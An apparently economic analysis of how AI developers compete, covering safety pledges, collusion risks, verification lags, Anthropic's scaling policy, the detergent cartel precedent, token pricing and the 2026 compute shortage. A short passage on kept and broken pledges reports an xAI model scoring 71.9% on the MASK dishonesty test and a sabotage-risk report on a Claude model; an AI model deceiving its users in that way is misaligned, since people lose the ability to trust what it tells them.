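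Firm 1 could avoid this result by sharing its cheaper method. Anthropic has published a description of its newer classifiers, which works against a strategy of keeping rivals' costs high. A small developer may still lack the data or staff to build something similar.

A safety threshold can also keep a new firm out. Suppose an incumbent monopolist earns 25 per period. An entrant would earn 16 under quantity competition and spend 14 on training, leaving it with 2. If a new rule requires a testing program that costs 3 per period, the entrant would lose 1, so it stays out. The incumbent already runs such a program, so the rule adds nothing to its costs, and it keeps earning 25 instead of 16. Consumer surplus is 12.5 instead of 24.

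The loss to society is smaller than the loss to buyers. Much of the entrant's revenue would have come from the incumbent, and training its model would have used resources. After subtracting that training cost, market welfare is 4.5 lower without the entrant. Total output is 3 units lower, so keeping the entrant out raises social welfare if each unit does more than 1.5 of external harm. The loss would be larger if the entrant could train its model more cheaply, as a company that starts from published weights often can.

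Developers can also hold rivals back by limiting what they publish. In Xu and colleagues' model, an incumbent sometimes restricts technical information to make it harder for customers to switch. A developer that withholds its weights for safety reasons may therefore also benefit commercially. But requiring full openness can reduce welfare, because an incumbent that can no longer keep its customers has no reason to offer a low initial fee, so it charges more at the start.

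### When safety demands help entrants

Safety requirements can also make entry easier. In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) model an incumbent and an entrant that each train a simple statistical model. Each company decides how much of its training data to label with the most useful answers and how much with the safest ones. Users choose whichever product performs better.

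The incumbent loses its reputation if its product is too unsafe. The entrant faces a looser limit, because regulators often focus on the largest models and the public notices fewer failures at small companies. The incumbent therefore has to give up some performance for safety. More data can't remove that handicap, so an entrant with finite data can overtake an incumbent with unlimited data.

Jagadeesan and colleagues illustrate the size of this effect with a published estimate of how language models improve with data. If the entrant faces no safety limit, then over some range it needs only 8 times as much data when the incumbent's data grows 16-fold. Beyond that range, the entrant needs no additional data, however much the incumbent collects.

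The advantage shrinks quickly if the entrant has to meet a limit close to the incumbent's. Even with unlimited data, the entrant would then perform only slightly better than the incumbent. Each time that potential lead halves, the entrant needs about 8 times as much data to enter at first, and about 15 times as much once the lead is small. If both companies face the same limit, the advantage disappears.

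A voluntary promise binds only the developers that make it, and a law that exempts small developers binds only the larger ones. Both can help entrants, while a rule that imposes the same fixed cost on everyone is more likely to keep them out. This difference explains much of the conflict with the theory of raising rivals' costs.

Jagadeesan and colleagues warn, however, that easier entry could lead to a race to the bottom, because the entrant attracts customers by being less safe. Their model also leaves out customers who would pay for safety, and it covers only whether a company can enter, not whether it can survive. If an entrant grows large enough to attract the same scrutiny as the incumbent, it loses the advantage that let it enter.

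### The outsiders' complaints

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on leading developers to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favorably. Mistral, a French AI company, accused some incumbents of using the moment to consolidate their position by "pushing for regulation designed to favour them over competitors," The Indian Express reported. Raphael Auphan of Proton, a Swiss maker of privacy software, called the proposal "totally self-serving" and said the companies wanted to keep others dependent on their services.

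According to Xu and colleagues, a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organizations had made a related argument in July. The coalition wrote that open weights strengthen competition and help customers avoid depending on a single supplier.

The developers justify a joint slowdown on safety grounds, and Amodei argued that it would leave more time for safety work. Senior employees of several laboratories had said in July that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone, and they asked governments to support a global effort. This explains why the developers want outsiders included, but it doesn't fully answer Mistral, because a developer would want rules that bind its competitors whether it worried about harm moving elsewhere or hoped to weaken those competitors.

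Mistral's objection makes more sense as a complaint about regulation than about the slowdown itself. In the basic models, an outsider gains when its rivals sell less or improve their products more slowly, so it has reason to object only if it expects the rules to restrict its own business or raise its costs.

The design of a rule therefore matters more than who proposes it. A ceiling on capability, like the one OpenAI's chief scientist proposed, restricts the leaders first and gives companies such as Mistral time to catch up. A minimum level of safety spending that the leaders already meet restricts the companies behind them and makes it harder to catch up. If incumbents asked for the minimum but resisted the ceiling, it would be easier to believe they were acting out of self-interest. That charge would be weaker if they also offered to share their safety tools, or accepted requirements that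 cost small developers proportionally less.

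## Public pledges in repeated competition

A developer can break a pledge it has signed. In the running example, either firm could raise its profit by quietly exceeding a joint cap while its rival obeyed it. Nothing would stop a firm from cheating in a single round of competition. But developers compete month after month, so a firm that cheats now may lose its rival's cooperation later.

### When keeping a pledge pays

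Suppose each firm follows a grim trigger strategy, keeping the pledge as long as the other does and returning to ordinary competition for good once it sees a breach. Let C be a firm's monthly profit when both keep the pledge, D its monthly profit when it alone breaks it, and N its monthly profit under ordinary competition. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of profit next month. It is lower when interest rates are high, or when the market may soon change so much that the arrangement no longer matters.

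Keeping the pledge brings in C every month, which is worth C/(1 − δ) today. Cheating brings in D once and N from then on:

D + δN/(1 − δ)

Keeping the pledge is therefore at least as profitable if:

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

The numerator is what a firm gains in the month it cheats, and the denominator is how far its profit falls when the rival stops cooperating. The table applies the condition to a pledge that holds both firms to the cartel outcome.

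| | Quantity competition | Price competition |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the pledge (C) | 16.67 | 16.67 |
| One firm cheats (D) | 17.36 | 18.75 |
| Normal competition (N) | 16 | 14.81 |
| Lowest discount factor | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Firms that compete on price gain more by cheating than firms that compete on quantity, but they also lose more afterward, so the two thresholds are close. Cooperation is harder with more firms. For the previous section's five firms, which compete on quantity and sell identical products, the threshold is 0.64.

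This condition for keeping an agreement doesn't depend on external harm or consumer surplus, so it is the same for a cartel and for a safety pledge that limits sales. Anything that helps firms keep one therefore helps them keep the other. Publicity, for example, lets every firm see what its rivals have promised and what would count as a breach, which the members of a secret cartel have to work out in private.

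A firm that pledges alone can't rely on its rival to enforce the pledge. If firm 1 caps its sales at 3.33 and its quantity-setting rival promises nothing, firm 1 earns 15.3 a month instead of 16. The rival can't punish a breach by returning to normal competition, because firm 1 would prefer that. The penalty has to come from customers, employees, investors or a court. At a monthly discount factor of 0.95, the pledge costs firm 1 a total of 14.4, so the reputational damage from a breach would have to cost about 90% of a month's profit for firm 1 to keep its pledge.

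### How quickly a breach comes to light

So far the rival has noticed cheating after one month. If it takes L months, the cheating firm earns D for all of them, and the condition becomes:

δ^L ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

At a monthly discount factor of 0.95, cooperation at the cartel output survives a lag of up to 13 months under quantity competition, and the cartel price survives a lag of up to 12 months under price competition. This discount factor makes a profit a year away worth only 54% of one today, which might suit an industry whose products go out of date quickly. The longest lags depend heavily on the discount factor, rising to 66 and 63 months at 0.99 and falling to six months in both cases at 0.90.

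The firms might also agree on a cap looser or tighter than the cartel's. The table lists several caps under quantity competition and the level of external harm at which each would be best for society.

| Joint cap per firm | Best if harm per unit is | Profit per firm | Lowest discount factor | Longest lag at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67 | 4.5 | 16.5 | 0.26 | 26 months |
| 3.33 (cartel) | 5 | 16.7 | 0.51 | 13 months |
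| 3.00 | 5.5 | 16.5 | 0.76 | 5 months |
| 2.80 | 5.8 | 16.2 | 0.90 | 1 month |
| 2.67 | 6 | 16 | 1 | None |

The more dangerous the product, the faster a breach must be detected for the agreement to last. At a harm of 6, the best cap leaves the firms no better off than normal competition, so the threat of ending the agreement does not deter a breach, and only an outside penalty can.

Firms can sustain a cartel even with slow monitoring. If they already learn about each other's output within a year, they don't need faster checks to sustain the cartel outcome, but faster checks do let them keep to stricter limits. If a breach would otherwise stay hidden for two years, checks every six months would make both the cartel and the pledge workable.

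### When cheating wins the race

The calculation assumes that a cheating firm eventually returns to normal competition. In a race to build more capable AI, it might instead get so far ahead that its rival never catches up. Suppose a firm that breaks a sales cap by secretly developing a better model has some chance of becoming a monopolist and earning 25 a month, and otherwise returns to quantity competition and earns 16. If that chance exceeds 7.4%, the firm expects to earn more after the agreement ends than the 16.7 it would earn by cooperating, so it will cheat however patient it is. Under price competition, the threshold is 18%.

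Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* identifies the same problem. It argues that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer that continues while others pause could take the lead. Early detection therefore brings the punishment forward and can also stop the cheating firm before its lead becomes permanent.

### What outside evaluators and public reports change

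Developers publish their list prices, so rivals can usually see a price cut the same day, though not a private discount to a large customer. Rivals can't easily see whether a developer has weakened a classifier or started a large training run. Evaluators who check safeguards therefore help enforce a safety pledge more than they help enforce a price cartel. That advantage disappears if the evaluators also share sales forecasts, customer lists or plans for new capacity with competitors, who could use them to enforce a limit on output.

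Evaluators can also wrongly report a breach. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that this happens and ends the agreement. Cooperation then lasts 20 months on average, and the firms behave as if their discount factor were 0.90 instead of 0.95. The cartel cap still holds, but the cap of 2.80 units just fails because it needs a slightly higher discount factor.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, provides for a public Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the safeguards in place and any changes since the last one. Outside reviewers must examine a report if it covers a model that could greatly speed up AI research and omits information needed to judge the risk. Anthropic will ask them to comment publicly within 30 days, so they could expose a lapse within about seven months if the report contained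 enough information to find it.

A third party also reviews the company's compliance about once a year, but the review covers only its main procedures. Reviewers could confirm that Anthropic had published every report on time without judging whether its models were safe. Version 3.2, adopted in April, strengthened the outside check. According to Anthropic (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an external review and must approve the reviewers.

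Reports shorten the lag but don't impose a penalty. *The Voluntary Brake*, a commentary on the new policy, objects that nobody outside the company gains the authority to halt a release, though it acknowledges that regulators and auditors may not yet be competent enough to hold that authority. A report can still lead others to penalize the company, for example when a customer cancels a contract or an employee resigns. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed embedding evaluators inside developers, which would shorten the lag further.

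### Why Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, contained a unilateral pledge. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that promise.

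Anthropic's main reason was that catastrophic risk depends on all developers. If one paused while others continued with weak protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead."

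In a post published with the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. Capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, so the company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Governments had moved slowly on safety. And some of the safeguards it expected to need at higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible."

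The argument about competitors is plausible, but it depends on how much of the withdrawn activity they replace. One firm's restraint backfires more easily when several firms outside the pledge offer similar products, as may be the case among frontier developers. A developer that falls behind may also lose influence over the others. But Anthropic said the situation it feared had not yet arisen, which means it changed the policy in anticipation.

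The old pledge also gave Anthropic a reason to underestimate its own models' capabilities. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). He doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgments as a result. Still, a company can more easily evade a pledge that depends on a measurement when it does the measuring itself.

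The unilateral policy seems to have had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic credits it with speeding up the development of its classifiers, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. If they did so in response to Anthropic, safety policies were strategic complements, at least while they were easy to implement. Anthropic says it could implement its existing safeguards on its own but might not be able to do the same with the next set.

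### What Anthropic promises if others act

The new policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first is to delay if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead.

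The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make that argument. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay if necessary. Under the third, if a competitor adopts a much better individual safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

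None of this obliges Anthropic to delay when it is level with several competitors and one of them is careless. Pausing would hurt Anthropic most in that case, because the careless competitor could take its place. The condition also becomes harder to meet as the number of developers grows. If each of five competitors independently had a 90% chance of adopting strong protections, the chance that all five would do so is only 59%. Version 3.1 adds that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, but doesn't commit it to doing so.

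Anthropic goes further in the June essay, saying it expects that it would slow down or pause if others at or near the frontier did so too and each could verify that the others had stopped. It admits that the means of verification don't exist yet.

Until they do, Anthropic gives up nothing by making the statement. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing a week earlier, and that some observers wondered whether it was trying to stir up interest. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had previously accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda." A promise that requires no sacrifice is poor evidence of motive, but it can still be useful because competitors who would also prefer a joint pause learn that they might get one.

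### Conditional pledges and price matching

Retailers make a similar promise when they offer to match any lower price, which can sustain a cartel price even though it sounds competitive. In the running example, each firm earns 16.7 when both charge 5. A firm that cuts its price to 3.75 earns 18.8 if its rival stays at 5, but only 15.6 if the rival matches the cut at once. With immediate matching, neither firm has a reason to cut. In the formula, matching reduces L to zero, so the condition holds at any discount factor.

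A conditional pause works the same way. In the earlier release example, each firm did best by releasing alone. Suppose firm 1 promises to wait only if firm 2 verifiably waits. Firm 2 can no longer release alone, because firm 1 would release too. Firm 2 therefore earns 16 by waiting and 15.4 by releasing, so it waits. If firm 1 had promised to wait unconditionally, firm 2 would have released and firm 1 would have earned 15.0.

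If both firms make only conditional promises, however, they keep their word whether both wait or both release. Someone still has to set a date or take the first step. According to the essay, a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who adjudicates. A shop's price guarantee settles most of these points in advance.

Customers also enforce price matching. A buyer who finds a lower price elsewhere gains by showing it to the shop, but few of a developer's customers would know about a hidden training run or benefit from reporting it. A conditional pause is therefore harder to sustain than a matched price.

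A shoe seller's promise to match a competitor's price and an AI developer's promise to pause development can both be collusive in effect. However, the pause might also protect bystanders from harm, which matching shoe prices does not do.

If buyers value a safeguard, a developer adopts it partly to win customers from its rivals. A promise to match better safeguards, such as Anthropic's, takes away that gain. In the earlier safety-effort example, if each firm expected the other to match its effort fully, both would choose the same low effort as if they had agreed to limit it.

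The effect reverses for safeguards that protect only bystanders. Their running costs hurt a developer less if its rival bears them too, so a rival's promise to match reduces what the developer loses by adopting them first. Developers that want to encourage each other to adopt safeguards should therefore promise to match those that protect bystanders and compete on those that protect customers.

### Voluntary pledges with penalties

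*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies conditional pledges that carry a penalty. In its model, two teams race to finish a technology that takes about 100 rounds of work at normal speed. A team can take precautions, which cost 1 per round, or skip them and work s times as fast. The teams share a benefit of 4 per round in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a prize of 10,000. A team that skips precautions may suffer a disaster and lose all its gains.

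The teams don't calculate the best strategy. They tend to copy whichever strategies have done well, as in models of evolution. When the prize is large relative to the benefits along the way, the probability of disaster, p, determines the result:

- If p is below 1 − 1/s, the teams skip precautions and do better on average by skipping them.
- If p is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), they would do better if both took precautions, but they end up skipping them.
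- If p is above 1 − 1/(3s), they take precautions without any rule.

If skipping precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the conflict arises when the risk is between 33% and 78%. Punishing every team that skips them helps in this range, but below it, punishment discourages risks that are worth taking in the model. A regulator would have to know the risk in advance to know whether punishment would help.

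In Han and colleagues' model, teams instead choose before the race whether to offer to sign a safety pledge, which takes effect only if both sign. A team that signs and then skips precautions is slowed down, either by an outside institution or by its partner, which also slows itself down by doing so. A team that refuses to sign faces no penalty, but a partner that would have cooperated then skips precautions too.

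The researchers find that this arrangement avoids over-regulation when the risk is low and leads to significantly more safety in the range of conflict than punishment alone. They also conclude that a voluntary approach needs some enforcement to work. Anthropic's pledges include the condition on rivals but no comparable penalty.

The model measures social welfare by the teams' own payoffs, so the argument against over-regulation is weaker once bystanders are counted. If a disaster also harms bystanders by as much as the prize is worth, precautions become worthwhile for society at a risk of 17% instead of 33%. At risks between 17% and 33%, two teams could honestly refuse the pledge and benefit from refusing, while bystanders bear the losses.

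### Which pledges developers have kept

Gallagher reviews recent cases collected by The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to and violations of AI companies' safety policies. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classified as having high cyber capability. According to Gallagher, that classification should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behavior under OpenAI's own framework. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear.

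Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update materially improved a model's performance. That same month, it released a version of Gemini's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said the evaluations of the older model applied, then said it had run additional ones. A week later it published documentation for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests Deep Think had been running on a new model.

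In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model with a dishonesty rate above 50% on a test called MASK. One week later it released a coding model with a rate of 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding. It later released another model with a rate of 49%.

Developers have kept some pledges too. Anthropic introduced its stricter safeguards in May 2025 and published a promised report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. By April 2026, it said it had met two of the goals in its new safety roadmap. Its review of the first year under the original policy found small lapses, including a set of evaluations finished three days late. These accounts come from the company, and a watchdog looks for violations, so neither source shows what share of pledges developers keep. Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that 12 companies had published or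 updated safety frameworks in 2025 but that outside assessments of compliance were still limited.

In the disputed cases, nobody had the power to decide whether the company had broken its rule. This seems to have been a bigger problem than slow detection, since outsiders could compare the xAI model's score with the limit almost immediately, and the doubts about Google emerged within about a week. When a pledge is ambiguous, the company can deny a breach, leaving its rivals and the public unsure whether a penalty is due.

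The legal penalties are also small. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, with a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. When Gallagher wrote, Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year, or more than $1 million every half hour.

The law may encourage weaker promises. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than its voluntary policy and without binding safeguards. A company that can choose which promises the law enforces has a reason to submit the easy ones. Higher fines alone would strengthen that incentive, so they would need to come with minimum requirements for the framework's contents.

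### The washing powder cartel

A public-interest program can also help firms collude on price. In April 2011, the European Commission fined Procter & Gamble and Unilever a total of €315.2 million for running a washing powder cartel with Henkel. According to the Commission's press release, *Antitrust*, the cartel lasted from at least January 2002 to March 2005 and covered eight countries. It began when the companies carried out an initiative through their trade association to make detergents better for the environment.

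The initiative reduced the dose and weight of the powder and the amount of packaging. The European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji* (2011), the Polish edition of the official decision summary, explains how discussions about the initiative turned into collusion. The companies agreed not to use it to gain an advantage over one another, and tried to keep market shares unchanged. They also agreed not to lower prices when packages became lighter or smaller, and in some cases they jointly cut the number of washes in a package.

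They later also agreed to stop certain promotions and, in late 2004, to raise prices directly, with the market leader in each country moving first. They exchanged confidential information on prices and terms of sale, which made the rest easier to coordinate.

Firms can hurt buyers by agreeing to keep a price unchanged when costs fall. Suppose an environmental improvement lowers both firms' unit cost by 1 in the running example. Under price competition, the price would fall by 0.67 and consumer surplus would rise from 29.6 to 35.9. If the firms agree to keep the old price, consumer surplus stays at 29.6 and each firm earns 1.3 more than it would by competing. The cost of running a given AI model also tends to fall, so developers that agreed to hold prices steady during a safety program could be colluding even if they never raised a price.

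The environmental benefits may still have been real. A.I.S.E., the trade association behind the program, says in *Compaction of household laundry detergents enables significant environmental savings* that voluntary initiatives halved the average dose over 20 years. The trade magazine Happi reported that Joaquín Almunia, then the EU's competition commissioner, praised the association for promoting such initiatives and saw no need to punish it. The Commission objected that the companies had not needed to coordinate prices to meet the environmental goal.

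AI developers could face the same difficulty with a joint pause. Each fears that another will use the pause to get ahead, so they may want assurances that their relative positions will be the same afterward. Checking that nobody is secretly training a model helps enforce the pause, but a promise to preserve market shares would go beyond that and closely resemble the first thing the detergent makers agreed on.

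The authorities learned of the cartel only in May 2008, more than six years after it began, when Henkel revealed it and escaped a fine by doing so. The companies could watch each other's prices and packages in the shops the whole time.

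## How AI developers compete in practice

Detergent makers could see each other's prices in stores. AI developers also post their prices, but they rarely change them, and in 2026 several limited how much paying customers could use their products. AI developers therefore seem to compete differently in different parts of the market.

Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets businesses reach hundreds of models through one connection. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines OpenRouter's data with records of how companies use models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenRouter attracts mainly young software firms and makes switching easy, so its figures probably overstate how readily a typical company would change models.

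### Posted prices

AI of a given quality has become much cheaper. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports that its quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, or by about half each year. Demirer and colleagues find that the price of the cheapest model matching GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, fell far more steeply, by a factor of about 1,000 in two years.

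Du (2026) estimates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that AI model prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, but finds no clear decline for flagships. One reason is that models that reason at length before answering cost on average 31.5 times as much as models that don't.

We can't tell from falling prices alone whether firms compete on price or quantity, because firms in the running example pass on nearly the same share of a cost saving either way.

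Prices change far more often for open models than for closed ones. Demirer and colleagues find that, weighted by usage, the price of an open model changes in 10.5% of weeks and that of a closed model in 0.9%. At those rates, an open model would keep its price for about ten weeks and a closed model for about two years, which is longer than most models stay popular.

Prices for open models change often because many companies sell access to the same model. The number of companies hosting models on OpenRouter grew from 27 in late 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and some open models have more than 20 hosts. Hosts of the same model run the same weights but can differ in speed and reliability. This part of the market comes closest to textbook price competition, although hosts' prices for the same model still vary more than one would expect.

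Developers of closed models compete mainly by replacing their models with better ones at similar prices. Anthropic, for example, charged nearly the same price for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. This resembles economic models in which firms first choose quality and then compete for customers, except that the price hardly moves in the second stage. Replacement is also fast. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 handled about 60% of its traffic, and none of them had been on sale that February.

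The number of strong competitors has also grown. The OECD counts eight developers that offer the best available quality at some price, up from two about three years earlier. It says each model holds such a position for only a few months. Du reports that a standard index of market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, equivalent to going from about two equal-sized firms to about five.

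### Discounts and subscriptions

List prices do not fully reflect what customers pay. Demirer and colleagues could not include discounts for cached text, which a developer has already processed and can reuse at lower cost. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a developer can pass the saving from reuse on to customers, keep it as profit or spend it on quality. Where customers cannot easily switch developers, a developer may gain more by using cached text to keep them than by cutting its price.

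Many individuals and small teams pay a monthly subscription instead. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell plans at $100 and $200, so the plans differ mainly in the models and the amount of use they include. That amount can be hard to work out. Anthropic advertised its Max plans as giving 5 or 20 times more usage than the cheaper Pro plan, but two subscribers sued because the weekly caps do not rise in the same proportion. Anthropic replied that reasonable customers would take the figures to mean usage per session. NDTV reported that a federal judge allowed the claims of deceptive advertising, negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract to proceed.

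Customers who don't know how much they are buying can't compare prices per unit, so better value attracts fewer of them than it otherwise would. Charging by usage makes the comparison easier. In April 2026, OpenAI moved its business customers for Codex from a flat price per message to billing by the token, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*. GitHub also began charging for its Copilot coding tool by usage.

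### How buyers respond to prices

Demirer and colleagues estimated the elasticity of demand by comparing hosts of the same open model on the same day. When one host raised its price by 1%, its sales fell by about 1.1%, with a margin of error from roughly 0.7% to 1.5%.

An elasticity of 1.1 is surprisingly low for companies selling identical models. A host that takes its rivals' prices as given maximizes profit when its margin, as a share of the price, equals 1 divided by the elasticity. The estimate would therefore imply a margin of about 90% of the price, which is hard to believe where 20 hosts compete. More likely, customers take time to react, so day-to-day data capture only the beginning of their response. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for many requests, so the estimate partly measures how that software works.

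The estimate covers only open models, because the prices of closed ones change too rarely for this method. Nobody seems to have a credible estimate of how many customers would leave Anthropic for OpenAI if Anthropic raised its prices by 10%. That estimate would be the most useful one for applying the economic models in the earlier sections.

Demand for AI as a whole is probably less sensitive to price than demand for a single host, because customers who leave one host usually go to another. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, describes overall demand as inelastic. If the price elasticity of overall demand is constant and below 1, Seade's model implies that developers' profits rise when they all bear the same added cost.

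The evidence for this is weak, though. A simple comparison of prices and usage makes demand look less elastic than it is, because better models are both more expensive and more popular. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.55 when they ignored differences between models, half their estimate after accounting for them. Demand is also likely to become more responsive to price over time as companies find new uses for cheaper AI. Usage has risen sharply while quality-adjusted prices have fallen, although better models and greater familiarity have also contributed.

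### Switching between developers

Product launches give some indication of how interchangeable customers consider rival models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of the leading models from OpenAI and Google barely changed. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained a large market share later that year without causing an immediate drop in the use of other models. Its use seems to have come from new work rather than from work customers were already doing with rival models.

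These launches suggest that different developers' products are only moderate substitutes, at least over a few weeks. If so, the choice between the two basic models matters less. The table varies the coefficient that is set to 0.5 in the demand equations. A higher value means customers see the products as more alike.

| Similarity of the two products | Price above cost, quantity competition | Price above cost, price competition |
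|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| 0.5 (running example) | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 0.9 |

The form of competition has little effect on prices when products differ a lot, because each developer is then close to being a monopolist. It has a very large effect when products are nearly identical, so an error about the form of competition would matter most for routine work that many models do equally well.

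In any given month of mid-2025, slightly more than half of companies using AI models on Azure used only one. Most of the others still gave more than 90% of their work to a single model, and Demirer and colleagues interpret the remaining use as experimentation. Azure offered few popular closed models other than OpenAI's at the time, so these figures are weak evidence of how companies choose between developers.

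*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists several costs of switching providers, including lost chat history, links to other software, and collections of prompts and tests that a company has tuned to one model. It describes these costs as surmountable if the price difference is large enough. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* adds that storing an agent's long-term memory with one provider makes leaving more expensive, so switching can become harder even while token prices fall.

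Customers pay much more for closed models. Demirer and colleagues estimate that an open model costs 87% less than a closed one with the same score on a general index of ability. Even so, open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter fell from 45% in August 2025 to about a quarter in December. Switching costs can't explain much of the preference for closed models there, because the marketplace is designed to make switching easy. The index may miss abilities that matter to buyers, or buyers may avoid open models for other reasons, such as privacy concerns or a lack of customer support.

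Open models probably put the most pressure on mid-tier closed models. The Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* argues that customers who value AI least will move to open models and those who value it most will stay with premium models. A closed developer should then cut prices for the customers in between. This fits Du's finding that mid-tier prices fall steadily while flagship prices don't.

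### The compute shortage of 2026

A sudden rise in demand helps show whether supply is fixed. Developers with spare capacity can serve the extra customers at the existing price, while those without it must raise prices or turn customers away.

In early 2026, demand for Anthropic's services grew faster than its capacity. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reports that the company's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion in late 2025 to $30 billion in April. Its output must have grown substantially, so capacity was not completely fixed.

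Developers responded mainly by rationing. In late March, Anthropic made subscribers' five-hour allowances run out faster during busy weekday hours but left weekly limits unchanged. Geeky Gadgets' *Anthropic Quietly Tightens Claude’s Peak-Hour Session Usage Limits* reported that, according to Anthropic, about 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit before. Some heavy users ran through a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. OpenAI set daily limits for Plus subscribers and closed its video generator, Sora, partly to free computing power.

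A tighter usage limit is a price increase for a subscriber who uses the full allowance. If a $100 plan includes half as much use as before, each unit costs that subscriber twice as much, but a study of list prices would not detect the increase because the plan still costs $100.

The price of renting AI chips rose openly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. *AI compute crisis 2026*, a blog post by the investor Tunguz (2026), put the rent for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips at $4.08 an hour, up 48% in two months. It also reported that CoreWeave, which rents out such chips, had raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three.

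Anthropic relaxed its usage limits as soon as it had more computing power. In May it gained the use of Colossus 1, a data center built for xAI, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. ITPro's *Anthropic is increasing Claude Code usage limits* reports that Anthropic then doubled the five-hour limits on its coding tool and ended the peak-hour reductions for Pro and Max subscribers. It also let businesses on the lowest tier send its Opus models 500,000 tokens a minute instead of 30,000. Saini (2026), in *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*, reported a further permanent increase from September 14, which lowered the price per unit of usage by 20% for subscribers who used their whole weekly allowance.

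### When supply is fixed in advance

Developers have to order computing power long before they know how many customers they will have. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, which could bankrupt the company if demand fell short. A developer that buys too little loses customers to rivals.

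Commitments to computing capacity can run for years. The Geek's *Anthropic удвоила лимиты Claude Code для Pro, Max, Team и Enterprise*, a Russian-language report, describes Anthropic's contract with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity and a separate agreement with Google and Broadcom that should add capacity from 2027. As in Kreps and Scheinkman's model, developers choose capacity before prices, which leads to the Cournot outcome.

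That outcome applies only when a developer is running its chips near full load and cannot quickly rent more or free some from other work. Anthropic seems to have been in roughly this position in March and April 2026. If developers have plenty of idle chips, each can serve the customers it wins by undercutting its rivals, so a model of price competition describes the market better.

One complication is that a single developer's capacity can change quickly. Anthropic, for example, expected to have all of Colossus 1 within a month. But a deal of that kind mostly moves existing chips from one company to another, so it increases one firm's capacity much more than the industry's.

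The second is that the same chips can produce different amounts of service. Several weeks before the complaints about limits, the head of Claude Code said that Anthropic had lowered a default setting for the model's thinking. A model that thinks less uses fewer tokens per request, so the company can serve more people with the same hardware. Developers can also free chips for one service by closing another, which is part of why OpenAI ended Sora.

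Third, developers rationed instead of raising prices. In Kreps and Scheinkman's model, prices rise until demand just meets the available capacity. The Toulouse economists suggest that developers are putting growth ahead of short-term profit, since they charge most customers a simple price per token instead of using more complicated schemes that would extract more money. A developer that expects customers to stay for years may prefer annoying them with a temporary limit to driving them away with a higher price. Quantity competition then predicts developers' sales volumes better than their prices.

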